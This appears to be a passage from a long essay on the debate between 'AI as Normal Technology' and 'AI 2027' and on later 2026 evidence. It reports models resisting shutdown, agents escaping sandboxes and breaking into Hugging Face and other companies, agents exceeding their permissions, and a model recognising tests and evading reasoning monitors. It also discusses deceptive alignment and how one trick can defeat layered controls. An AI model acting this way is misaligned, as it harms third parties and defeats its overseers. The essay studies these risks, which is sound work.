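Narayanan and Kapoor argue in their guide to the essay that self-improvement wouldn't produce superintelligence, because the main obstacles to building and deploying powerful systems lie outside the systems. For example, better software can't by itself modernize American air traffic control, which still uses mid-20th-century technology despite the obvious drawbacks. They admit in a footnote that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if recursive self-improvement happens.

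Most of Alexander's argument about the speed of research misses the point of "AI as Normal Technology", which already says that its conclusions would hold however fast invention became. To refute it, he has to show that a capable system could get past the outside obstacles. He suggests this in a sentence or two, saying that AI companies with superintelligence could influence bureaucracies to cut red tape.

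Narayanan and Kapoor could reply with their prediction that AI won't be much better than humans at persuading people to act against their own interests. That prediction doesn't cover a minister who waives the safety rules for a new power plant because an AI company has promised jobs in her district. She thinks she is serving her own interests, and perhaps her voters' too, so the prediction could be correct and she could still waive the rules. Their case for safety needs the broader claim that institutions will keep their limits on AI even when powerful people expect to gain by removing them.

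### Whether control is enough

According to the essay, a machine that took its instructions dangerously literally would fail long before anyone gave it much responsibility. A robot told to fetch paper clips from the shop as quickly as possible might ignore traffic laws or steal the paper clips, and its owners would then shut it down and redesign it rather than put it in charge of a factory.

This argument is a good answer to the old story of a machine that destroys the world to make paper clips. It is weaker against a machine that behaves well in tests because it recognizes them as tests. Such a machine would follow the rules and be given more responsibility. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge this problem, called deceptive alignment, and say that some deception has already appeared in leading models. They call it a "mere engineering problem" that AI will help to solve, since defenders can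 examine a system's internal workings and use other AI systems to look for deception.

Alexander agrees that controls are valuable while AI is near the human level, because they buy time, but he doesn't think they would stop a superintelligence. He illustrates this with a joke by the computer scientist James Mickens, who divides all threats into Mossad (the Israeli intelligence service) and not-Mossad. A good password keeps out ordinary criminals but not Mossad. Spy agencies therefore also worry about their own employees' loyalty, and Alexander thinks AI companies should do the same.

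Layers of ordinary controls are excellent protection against accidents, as Narayanan and Kapoor say, but engineers can't assume the same protection against a system that is looking for a way around them. Suppose a harmful action has to get past five checks, and each independently misses one such action in ten. Only one in 100,000 will get through. Now suppose a single trick defeats all five checks, and a hostile system finds it 1 per cent of the time. About one in 100 will get through, and adding a sixth check that the same trick defeats won't help.

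Narayanan and Kapoor deny that a system as capable as Alexander's spy agency is possible, or even that the idea makes sense. But the deceptive robot only has to recognize a test, and it doesn't have to be superintelligent to do that. Narayanan and Kapoor are confident that engineers can deal with this case, but this is the least well supported part of the essay. They describe methods that may help and give little evidence of how well these would work against a system that was trying to hide something.

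"AI as Normal Technology" also compares AI with people who have AI to argue that people can stay in control. But having AI doesn't make people stronger if the system they rely on for monitoring is misleading them. This point deserved a place in Alexander's main argument, but he makes it briefly in an appendix, where he says that there is no defence if the attacker's and the defender's systems are both misaligned.

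### Whether to prepare for the worst

Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning the true risk may be zero and research could establish whether it is. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which in early 2025 seemed to have about a 2 per cent chance of hitting Earth in 2032, until further measurements settled the question. They contrast this with nuclear war, where more observation is unlikely to remove the uncertainty.

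Alexander denies that the distinction is sharp. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the middle half of estimates of the probability of a nuclear war before 2050 ran from 16 to 40 per cent, so nobody has an objective figure for that either. He also thinks ignoring speculative risks is dangerous. In March 2020 the economist Tyler Cowen described two attitudes to the new coronavirus. Some people looked at its rapid growth and expected a pandemic, and others thought that most alarming trends fizzle out. The second group had no good reason to expect this one to fizzle out, and governments that waited for certainty would have been too late to prepare.

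Alexander attacked the recommendation that governments pay little attention to such risks, but this was his own interpretation of "AI as Normal Technology", which he says makes no explicit recommendation on this point. In fact, the essay asks governments to fund research on AI risks, protect whistleblowers, require companies to report incidents, and build early warning systems. Alexander supports much of this and calls the authors about 75 per cent allies.

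Alexander is right, however, that Narayanan and Kapoor apply a double standard. They refuse to base policy on estimates of extinction because nobody has a reliable model of it, yet they want governments to act on AI's effects on trust between citizens, which nobody can model reliably either. The asteroid comparison also supports Alexander's argument better than theirs. Astronomers could wait for better measurements because they had seven years before the possible impact. If research on misalignment takes longer than the development of dangerous systems, governments will have to decide before they have the answer.

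He is less fair about timing. Narayanan and Kapoor give no dates for what follows their "normal" period, so he guesses that they mean 50 to 100 years, based on their remark that nobody at the start of the Industrial Revolution could have predicted electricity. He then argues that people should prepare even for distant dangers, and cites the national debt and antibiotic resistance as problems that earlier generations should have tackled. Narayanan and Kapoor had said only that trying to imagine the more distant future would be of little use. But even if it is too early to know what to prepare for, it may still make sense to avoid irreversible steps.

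Narayanan and Kapoor admit that releasing open models and having several regulators would make any future superintelligence harder to control. They would still do both cautiously, and they want governments to be ready to change course. They also say that a good policy should do no harm if its assumptions prove wrong. Open release fails that test because it can't be undone. Nonproliferation, which restricts who can have powerful AI, also fails because it could leave a few companies with great power over a technology that never needed such restrictions. The restrictions would be easier to repeal, though companies that had grown rich under them would probably lobby to keep them.

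Alexander says this conflict is smaller than the essay suggests, because hardly any safety group wants to ban open models while leaving the big companies alone. He expects the companies to reach dangerous capabilities first and would regulate them first. But he also mentions treaties that would keep advanced chips from some countries, which are a form of nonproliferation as Narayanan and Kapoor define it.

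In *Is artificial intelligence normal?*, published in May 2026, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) describes the essay as treating AI as a technology like electricity, the car and the internet. According to Kapoor and Narayanan, he agrees with them about jobs but thinks that AI's unpredictable new abilities justify extraordinary government action, including bans on releasing some products. They answer that government action is extraordinary if it restricts people before any harm has appeared, burdens companies for what criminals might do, or bypasses the usual democratic process, and that a measure needs stronger justification the more of these features it has. They also note that nuclear treaties worked as well as they did because a bomb needs enriched uranium, and that AI needs no ingredient that is as hard to obtain.

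Narayanan and Kapoor's position is now more precise than their earlier rejection of nonproliferation. They consider American limits on chip exports a modest measure about which reasonable people can disagree, and they think voluntary testing before release could give defenders time to prepare. They disagree with Alexander about how strong the case for a restriction must be. It would help if they said what evidence of danger would be enough, because waiting for "realized or demonstrated" harm would be too late to prevent the kind of accident he fears.

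### The word "normal" and the middle ground

Several critics objected mainly to the title. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, imagines AI workers so capable that people would argue about whether they were conscious and deserved legal rights. It argues that they would be a new intelligent form of life, unlike anything people have lived with since the Neanderthals, and that this would hardly be normal. But Narayanan and Kapoor think it is misleading to treat AI as humanlike, so the objection assumes what they deny. Prospect argues more moderately that AI is far less knowable than electricity.

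The LessWrong post *AI is Not Normal Technology*, first published on Substack by oliviahelens, suggests that the essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. This may explain the essay's popularity, but it doesn't address the argument. A commenter complained that the post repeated Alexander's reply. The author acknowledged a large overlap but had found that reply only after publishing.

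A reviewer for the legal review site Jotwell admires "AI as Normal Technology" as a bumper-sticker phrase but expects people to misinterpret it. Narayanan and Kapoor concede in the guide that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title in an ideal world. They say they never sorted technologies into normal and abnormal ones. Their claim, which they call very weak, is that AI affects society through a long chain of human decisions, which gives people many chances to influence the result.

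Almost everyone in these debates, including Alexander, could accept the weak claim, but it doesn't support the essay's conclusions. A person can believe in the long chain of decisions and still expect companies and armies to make most of them badly. To conclude that controlling AI needs no scientific breakthrough, Narayanan and Kapoor also need their stronger claims about limited superhuman ability and reliable control. The word "normal" matters most here because it makes the lessons of past technologies the default and leaves the other side to prove that AI is an exception. Choosing a default is reasonable when evidence is scarce, but the choice isn't evidence that AI will follow the pattern of past technologies.

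Narayanan and Kapoor think it is hard to find a middle position between their essay and "AI 2027" because each gives a complete but different account of how technology affects society. Someone who takes pieces from both may end up with contradictory views. They say that if they are wrong, they are more likely to be completely wrong than slightly wrong. When the "AI 2027" team asks them what 2027 will look like, they answer that it will look much like 2025, and they decline to describe 2035 or 2045. They point out that in 2021 Kokotajlo predicted the next few years of the technology remarkably well but got its social effects mostly wrong, as he admitted to one of them on a podcast. That is a good reason to distrust detailed scenarios, and also a reason to distrust confidence that the social effects will come slowly.

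Some people who expect superintelligence also reject a middle position. *The future will be weirder than that*, another post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that either AI progress slows or the world becomes radically strange, and that factory farming, for example, could not survive transformative AI.

Both sides make the choice too stark. AI could transform software research within a few years while hospitals and farms changed slowly, and whether this led to disaster would depend on what the research produced and who controlled it. Narayanan and Kapoor write in the guide that their economic and safety arguments hardly overlap, so a reader can consistently accept one and reject the other. Thompson does this, and they don't accuse him of contradicting himself. By the time they published the guide, they were also drafting a joint statement with the AI 2027 team about where they agreed.

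## The statement written jointly by authors of both camps

*Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025), the joint statement that Narayanan and Kapoor were drafting in September 2025, came out on 12 November on the blog of the magazine Asterisk. It sets out eleven points on which they agree with their three co-authors from the AI 2027 team, Kokotajlo, Larsen and Lifland. Alexander, who wrote the team's long reply to the essay, is not a co-author.

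Undark's *Will Artificial Intelligence Kill Us All?* (2024) had already brought Kokotajlo and Narayanan together to look for common ground, and the two debated again in June 2025 for Bankless' *AI DEBATE* (2025). According to a note in Asterisk, the statement began at a July 2025 workshop at CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. Larsen, Kapoor and the computer security researcher Nicholas Carlini spent two days there looking for near-term predictions on which they strongly disagreed, and were surprised to find none. Carlini wrote the first draft from conversations with the others, who rewrote it until they were satisfied that it represented their views.

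### What they agreed on

Much of the statement depends on the term "strong AGI". The five use it for AI systems that learn, adapt, work on their own and coordinate with each other at least as well as the best people, and that do virtually everything people can do, faster and more cheaply.

| Point of agreement | Kind of claim | Who gave ground |
|---|---|---|
| Until strong AGI arrives, AI will be a normal technology | Forecast | The AI 2027 authors |
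| Strong AGI within the next decade would not be normal | Conditional forecast | Narayanan and Kapoor, though partly by definition |
| AI will soon match experts on most existing benchmarks | Forecast | Neither |
| AI may still fail at everyday tasks in 2029, and strong AGI will probably not have arrived before then | Forecast | The AI 2027 authors, slightly |
| AI will matter at least as much as the internet | Forecast | Neither |
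| Nobody has solved alignment, and tests often miss the failures | Claim about present systems | Narayanan and Kapoor, slightly |
| AI must not control critical systems by itself | Policy | Neither |
| Companies should disclose their safety measures and submit to independent audits | Policy | Neither |
| Governments need the expertise to follow the technology | Policy | Neither |
| The spread of AI through the economy is generally good | Policy | Neither, though it was mainly Narayanan and Kapoor's theme |
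| A secret intelligence explosion would be dangerous | Policy | Narayanan and Kapoor |

The AI 2027 camp made the largest concession. They accept that until strong AGI, industries will hand tasks to AI slowly, as they become convinced that it is reliable. Alexander had argued that the boldest users would set the pace. They also accept that automating part of AI research will speed up the whole only moderately, because something else will then limit progress. They qualify this in a footnote, where they say they think AI might stop being a normal technology somewhat before strong AGI, especially if a long time passes between AI matching the best people at most jobs and matching them at nearly all.

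Narayanan and Kapoor now say that if strong AGI is developed and deployed within a decade, their view has failed or is no longer useful. This is a limited concession, compatible with what they wrote six months earlier in *AGI is not a milestone* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025), that a company's announcement of AGI would have no implications for businesses, policymakers or safety. Strong AGI as the statement defines it must already be reliable and adaptable, and they think a system could get there only through long experience of the real world, so a laboratory's announcement still wouldn't count.

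The five think it possible that by 2027 or 2028 a single AI system will outscore the best people on every capability benchmark in the technical reports for GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5. Narayanan and Kapoor repeat their view that such scores are weak evidence of how well AI does practical work. They expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years, although they decline to describe 2035.

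For everyday tasks, the example is booking a flight to Paris. A human travel agent might pick an inconvenient departure time, but wouldn't book a flight to London by accident. None of the five would be "that surprised" if AI systems still couldn't do this reliably at the end of 2029, and if they sometimes got lost on the airline's website and then lied about having finished. People with quite different expectations could sign that sentence, because someone who gives an event a 25 per cent chance shouldn't be very surprised when it happens, and neither should someone who gives it 75 per cent.

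The agreement about strong AGI was also narrow, and the AI 2027 authors say they only barely share it. Since their scenario appeared, Kokotajlo's median date had moved from 2028 to 2030, Larsen's from 2031 to 2033 and Lifland's from 2031 to 2035. A small change in Kokotajlo's estimate would have taken him out of the agreement.

Narayanan and Kapoor's essay had treated deceptive AI as an engineering problem. In the joint statement they went further, agreeing that AI systems will stay misaligned on the current trajectory, often in ways that evaluations don't detect. This concession concerns the weakest part of their case for control, which is that a system might behave well only in tests. The AI 2027 authors agreed in return that alignment should not be the only defence and that every AI system should be treated as possibly misaligned. They still expect other controls to fail as systems become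 increasingly superhuman.

The warning about secrecy is the policy point that fits the essay least well. If inventions have large effects only after years of diffusion, it isn't obvious why rapid progress inside one laboratory could be catastrophic. Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that secrecy would prevent the oversight and coordination that society needs to adapt. That is reasonable, but it means accepting that events inside a company can be dangerous before its products spread.

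### What would change their minds

The five still disagree about whether strong AGI is coming soon, because they expect different things to hold it back. The AI 2027 team thinks it more likely than not that AI companies will automate AI research and reach superintelligence within a decade, with progress speeding up dramatically once the automation is complete. Narayanan and Kapoor think progress will depend on feedback from the outside world, which better software can't speed up. The two sides also disagree about how long AI will keep failing at everyday tasks. The AI 2027 team thinks developers will fix these failures plausibly within five years and probably within ten, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect it to take much longer.

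Narayanan had discussed this limit with the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* They give the example of a travel-booking agent, which has to fail in real conditions to learn from its mistakes. Its developers must wait for the data, and customers may not want to be test subjects. A commenter on *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* takes Narayanan to mean in the interview that he would change his view significantly if a fairly general personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026. This is a good test because anyone can try the assistant.

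The AI 2027 authors name nothing comparable in the statement. A reader of the Asterisk post asked what evidence in the next two or three years would most change each side's view. The reader also asked whether AI that did 60 to 70 per cent of AI research, while people supplied the creative ideas, would still count as normal. The statement implies it would. If AI did 70 per cent of the work instantly and people did the rest at their usual speed, research would go a little over three times as fast. But the five never say how large a speed-up counts as dramatic, so one side could call a threefold gain normal while the other called it the start of the explosion.

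Their agreement about the next few years makes the dispute harder to settle. Suppose both sides give an 80 per cent chance that AI will master the benchmarks by 2028. If it does, a neutral reader has no reason to move towards either side, because both thought it equally likely. But suppose AI 2027 gives a 60 per cent chance of a reliable booking assistant by some date, and Narayanan and Kapoor give it 20 per cent. If the assistant appears by then, the odds in favour of the AI 2027 view triple, and if it doesn't, they halve. Only forecasts on which the two sides differ can help decide between them, and the workshop participants found none that they held strongly.

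The five recognized the problem and called for measurements that would show which future was coming. They said they were continuing to work on some together. In April 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor helped launch CRUX, a project that tests AI on long, messy tasks outside the laboratory. Its first test asked an AI agent to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities*, the post that introduced the project, explains that such tests can reveal what benchmarks miss, and the two sides disagree about how much that is.

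But CRUX doesn't seem to be the promised collaboration. Its paper, *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026), has 18 authors, none of them from the AI 2027 team. Narayanan and Kapoor's list of their main essays up to August 2026 includes no second piece written with that team. A test would also need both sides to say beforehand what result they expect. Otherwise, if an agent published an app, the AI 2027 authors could see it as a step towards strong AGI, while Narayanan and Kapoor could see it as another useful product.

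### Whether the policies depend on avoiding the long term

The five say they support measures that make sense in any plausible future. Audits, whistleblower protection and expert government staff fit this description well, because they would help with fraud and faulty products even if superintelligence never came. People can agree on these measures without putting off any of their arguments.

Agreement on more expensive measures depends on how likely each side thinks the danger is. Suppose a policy would prevent damage worth 1,000 if a dangerous superintelligence appeared, and would do no other good. Someone who gave that event a 10 per cent chance should be willing to pay up to 100 for the policy, and someone who gave it a 0.1 per cent chance should pay no more than 1. Both can support the policy if it costs less than 1, but they can't agree on it at 20 until they settle how likely the danger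 is. The agreement depends on the statement leaving out the measures that had divided the two sides: limits on computing power, licences for powerful models, rules on open release and a pause.

Both sides support the ban on AI control of critical systems, but the AI 2027 authors, although they fear AI more, are more open to letting it govern eventually. A footnote explains that they might accept handing important decisions to AI once somebody has rigorously shown it to be aligned or adequately controlled. Narayanan and Kapoor expect controlling AI to remain one of the main jobs left for people.

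Kokotajlo's group has since developed its more ambitious proposals separately. He told Lawfare about a scenario in which the government follows the group's recommendations. He considers this a good way to examine a policy, because many plans prove unworkable when people work through them in detail.

### Thompson's objection and the case for resilience

The journalist Derek Thompson, who accepts the essay's economic argument but rejects its view of risk, published his objection on 6 May 2026. He thinks new technologies normally create bubbles and monopolies, destroy some jobs and create others, and go through a dangerous early period before regulators catch up, as American meatpacking and coal mining did. The economy also looked normal to him, with average growth, unemployment below 5 per cent, and rising employment and wages for radiologists, whose work had seemed easy to automate.

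Thompson worries that AI could improve itself. Cars changed the world, he writes, but "they did not transform themselves into fighter jets and coronaviruses." According to Kapoor and Narayanan, he also argues that every general-purpose technology brings risks that experience with earlier ones doesn't help people foresee, and that AI's risks are unpredictable enough to justify banning some products. A few weeks earlier, he had written about Anthropic's voluntary decision to hold back its Claude Mythos model, which the company said was too dangerous to release to the broader public.

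Kapoor and Narayanan answered him on 21 May in "Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?", which the Knight First Amendment Institute also published. They explain what makes an intervention extraordinary and argue that restrictions on AI would have to keep growing. Freely available models are at most a few months behind the best ones, they say, so modest restrictions would gain only a few months. To gain more time, a government would have to license new models, restrict open ones, and perhaps control where researchers could move. They ask supporters of restrictions where they would stop.

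That is a fair request, and they have examples of governments going too far. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft would have made it a crime to distribute any bomb-making information on the internet. The federal government also restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Courts and later administrations undid those restrictions, and encryption later made online banking possible. But nobody feared that one encrypted message could kill a million people. Thompson could accept that governments sometimes exaggerate a danger, as these examples show, and still deny that they are exaggerating this one.

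Kapoor and Narayanan still prefer resilience. When computer worms began spreading across the internet, companies paid people to report flaws, improved their testing and distributed fixes faster, and governments didn't restrict access to computers. For years, programs called fuzzers have found software flaws far faster than people can, by trying huge numbers of odd inputs to see which ones cause a failure. Anyone can download fuzzers, yet they have helped defenders more than attackers, partly because defenders have deeper access to their own systems. In biology, an attacker still needs materials, equipment and practical skill, so governments can screen orders for synthetic DNA and track dangerous substances, which helps whether or not the attacker used AI.

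The comparison with fuzzers is useful but incomplete. After a fuzzer finds a flaw, a skilled person has to turn it into an attack, whereas an AI agent might do much of that work too. Kapoor and Narayanan's own theory of diffusion also creates a difficulty, since schools and small hospitals will adopt the new defences slowly while attackers move immediately. They admit that such places are at real risk and don't expect a smooth transition.

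This makes a delay of a few months more valuable than they suggest. Suppose a new model can exploit a flaw in hospital software, and every two months half of the hospitals that still have the flaw repair it. Every hospital is exposed if criminals get the model immediately, but only a quarter are if criminals get it four months later. Kapoor and Narayanan accept a version of this point when they argue for testing before release. The delay helps only if hospitals use it to make repairs, so a government that wants the benefit of restrictions also has to pay for resilience.

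They are candid about why governments haven't done so. Resilience needs legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies, and they think the American federal government is bad at all of this, whereas a president acting alone can restrict a few companies. Half a year after the joint statement, they had yet to see concrete federal action even on transparency, auditing and protection for safety researchers, which was discouraging because both camps agree on these proposals. The government's failure to act is also a problem for their own argument, because a weak policy may protect people better than a good one if the government can carry out only the weak one.

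### Self-improvement and the later debates

The reply to Thompson is about people who misuse AI and says little about AI systems that escape control, which are the greatest concern in AI 2027. Kapoor and Kokotajlo debated their wider disagreement on stage in San Francisco, in an episode that Hard Fork (2026) released on 19 June. Kapoor argued for gradual diffusion, and Kokotajlo argued that an unprecedented acceleration was imminent. Their joint statement, which is on the episode's reading list, had evidently left them with more to debate.

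Narayanan has since been more explicit about what would invalidate his framework. In Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, he said that existential threats are a valid concern and that he is glad people study them, though he expects AI's effects to take decades. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026), a talk to machine learning researchers in Seoul, he said that the framework is correct "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as one caused by recursive self-improvement.

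In September Narayanan went further in a Substack post about Anthropic's figures on how much of its AI research is led by its own models. He doesn't think the figures show that an intelligence explosion is coming. Companies can delegate a task to AI without automating the whole process, and making researchers more productive doesn't necessarily speed up science, particularly if they all use similar models and end up with similar ideas. He expects people to keep the work that is hard to specify, which also gives them chances to check what AI is doing. But AI that built its successors without people could remove those chances. He called regulating this kind of development more important and practical than limiting computing power.

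A rule against fully autonomous self-improvement would go beyond the joint statement, which asked governments only to watch for a secret intelligence explosion. The rule would be precautionary, since nobody has yet suffered harm from such self-improvement. It would do better on the other two tests that Narayanan and Kapoor apply, because it would restrict the companies creating the danger and a legislature could pass it as an ordinary law. Narayanan still thinks that self-improvement wouldn't produce superintelligence, so he and Kokotajlo could support the same rule for different reasons. Its wording would matter a great deal. A company could claim that a person was in charge even if a manager approved 500 AI-designed experiments in an eight-hour day, spending less than a minute on each.

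Kokotajlo instead moved back towards early dates. In November 2026 he debated the AI researcher Ege Erdil on a podcast, *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). He gave a more than 50 per cent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Erdil gave about 20 per cent. The AI Futures Project had also shortened its timelines, according to *Quickly, There's No Time* on Mowshowitz's blog. This update followed a study by the evaluation group METR, which found, according to *Iron Makes Iron*, that Anthropic's models were probably improving at about twice their earlier rate. After about a year, Kokotajlo therefore no longer supported the joint forecast that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029.

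Kokotajlo and Erdil agreed that even a 20 per cent chance was high enough to require a serious plan, and that the United States should stop antagonizing China if it may need a treaty. Their disagreements included how future AI systems that vastly outnumber and outthink people would treat them, and how much comfort to take from the fact that present systems mostly seem nice.

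## What later evidence says about the disputed claims

In 2019 hardly any AI systems acted on their own, so Russell argued from a coffee robot and Zador and LeCun argued from elephants. Companies now run AI agents by the thousand, and the agents' behaviour bears on four claims that skeptics made in these exchanges:

- Machines won't protect themselves or exceed their instructions unless somebody builds them to.
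- Designers will notice a bad objective and correct it in time.
- Language models are a dead end, or human-level AI is far off.
- Adoption will be slow however capable AI becomes.

The claim about instructions now looks the weakest, and the one about slow adoption the strongest.

### Resisting shutdown and exceeding instructions

In laboratory tests, some leading language models have resisted shutdown in order to finish a task, although clearer instructions greatly reduced or removed the resistance. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) doesn't expect skeptics to dispute that some current systems resist shutdown in some situations, or that some future ones will if nobody intervenes. He disputes the further claim that systems will resist shutdown when their actions would cause an existential catastrophe. The tests involved no serious harm, and the models had no reason to think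 that shutdown would do more than interrupt their work.

He is right that the next step needs more evidence. But his concession already contradicts the 2019 article, in which Zador and LeCun argued that a machine with no history of evolution has no drive to survive. Nobody bred these models to survive or told them to avoid shutdown. They may have picked up the behaviour from human writing, or from training that rewarded them for finishing tasks, and either could happen without an engineer intending it.

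The effect of clearer instructions supports LeCun's other argument, that any competent designer would include a safeguard term. An instruction to accept shutdown serves the same purpose as that term, and it worked for most models. But the first wording people tried didn't always work, and a designer might not get a second try with a more dangerous system.

In July 2026, OpenAI models in an internal cybersecurity evaluation got past the controls meant to isolate them and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. LeCun told Forlini that the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do". He blamed leaky, badly designed sandboxes, the closed environments in which companies test AI. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the models' actions as misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks.

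Both descriptions can be true, because "asked" can refer to the test the agents had to pass or to what the evaluators wanted from it. Either reading weakens the skeptics' claim. If LeCun is right, the agents pursued an objective that left out something every engineer at the company would have wanted included, which is the mistake Russell warned about. If OpenAI is right, the agents exceeded their instructions.

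Nobody involved thinks the agents were malicious. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account, saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". This makes the agents unlike the hateful machines of science fiction, but it doesn't count against Russell's argument, because his coffee robot had no malice either.

The July incident is weaker evidence of self-preservation, since OpenAI attributes the models' behaviour to their efforts to solve the evaluation problem and not to any wish to keep running. The models were also taking a test of hacking ability under reduced safeguards, so their behaviour is little evidence of how often an ordinary office assistant would do the same. To show that a machine will resist shutdown even when this harms people, proponents would need a case that involves both shutdown and real victims. The laboratory findings on shutdown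 involve low stakes, and the July incident, though it had real victims, doesn't seem to have been about shutdown.

### Whether designers notice in time

LeCun once compared an AI system without safeguards to a car without brakes, which nobody would have a reason to build. OpenAI (2026) concluded in its technical report that the guardrails it uses in its products would have detected the July incident as unsafe. It ran the evaluation with reduced safeguards, presumably to see what the models could do, so competent people can evidently have an ordinary reason to reduce them.

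OpenAI also had time to notice the problem. The behaviour had emerged in its research environment more than two months earlier, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*, and the company judged it as much a failure of alignment as of security. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warnings. Hugging Face detected the intrusion about a week before OpenAI announced that its models were responsible.

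That last detail comes from KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, which also lists similar disclosures by Anthropic, Meta and Google. Google's model broke into three companies in May, and Google disclosed this in September after a newspaper asked about it. LeCun's explanation would fit one careless company well. With four, he has to say that much of the industry is careless. He more or less does, since he told Forlini that many AI laboratories lack a basic understanding of cybersecurity. But his case for safety relies on competent engineers, and these companies employ the engineers building the most powerful systems.

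The companies' later actions are better evidence for his side. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported on 18 August that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety. In September, a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI stopped training its most capable models for 11 days. During the pause, it had teams of agents try to escape from its test environments and repaired the flaws they found. It resumed training on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

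OpenAI also held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). It had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorized behaviour.

A skeptic can fairly say that this is how engineers made aircraft safe, and that nobody died this time. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports an improvement on a test, which the company based on the July incident, of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task will exceed its permissions. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 48 per cent of cases without its usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra did so in none.

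Finding zero failures is encouraging, but how encouraging depends on the number of trials. A model that misbehaves in 1 per cent of cases has about a 5 per cent chance of getting through 300 trials without a fault, and would fail about 10,000 times in a million similar tasks. Applying this result to ordinary use also assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as it does elsewhere. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by Mowshowitz, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, showed more signs of recognizing tests than GPT-6 Astra had. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing this, but monitoring written reasoning was one of the corrections it had announced after July.

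Proponents can also point out that the September escape came after the August repairs. OpenAI has since told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, found further weaknesses in OpenAI's systems, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the company's monitors. OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups hadn't verified the fixes.

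It is also unclear whether such repairs address the cause, since a company can seal a sandbox without changing what made its models try to leave. METR has called for investigations into whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the planned fixes would deal with that. According to The Decoder, METR believes a full investigation could take weeks or months. Three investigators spent a total of six days working at OpenAI for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

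Anthropic's delay is different because, according to Amodei, no incident prompted it. On 30 November the company paused the general release of new frontier models and moved the start of training for its next one from November to January. It will also wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to do research on future models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Mathur adds in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects and had fixed over 18,000 security problems in its own systems.

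LeCun could cite this as proof that companies hold back when they need to, as he predicted at the Munk Debate. But Amodei acted on fears that LeCun calls deluded. If companies correct their mistakes partly because their leaders are afraid, LeCun can't rely on those corrections while telling the leaders to stop worrying.

In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems of today's systems but calls even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate" for future ones. The events of 2026 can't settle whether he is right. They show that companies can notice and correct a fault within months, after it has harmed somebody else. That is soon enough for faults like these, but Tegmark's argument in Toronto was about a first accident that leaves nobody able to correct the fault.

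### Language models and human-level AI

LeCun hasn't softened his view of language models. In September 2026 he told an audience at Sciences Po in Paris that they are very limited and not a viable path to human-like intelligence, according to Alliancy's *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* (2026). 박 reports that LeCun said in Seoul the next month that current AI only reproduces knowledge people have already accumulated, except in mathematics and software development.

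LeCun's exception is important to the argument about risk because Kokotajlo's scenario begins with AI that writes software and does AI research, and the July incident also took place entirely in software. A language model could be unable to load a dishwasher and still be dangerous in the fields where LeCun admits it does more than repeat what people know. Even if he is right that language models are a dead end, proponents can reply that they can still become capable enough to cause harm.

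Recent results count more strongly against Mitchell's 2023 view that human-level AI was not in the foreseeable future. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of how efficiently a system learns new skills in unfamiliar puzzle environments, which is close to the abstraction she has long studied. The ARC Prize Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* reports that the best model scored about 0.5 per cent when the benchmark launched in March 2026. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that in September GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 per cent with special supporting software and 62.7 per cent with the standard software. With the special software, it used about half as many actions per level as people did.

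OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that people may later date AGI to about this time, and perhaps to this model. The benchmark's organizers replied that a high score doesn't prove AGI, because the puzzles are closed and predictable, unlike the real world. That is a good reason to reject Brockman's claim, but it doesn't justify a confident forecast that such abilities are decades away, since even the lower score is more than 100 times the best score from six months earlier.

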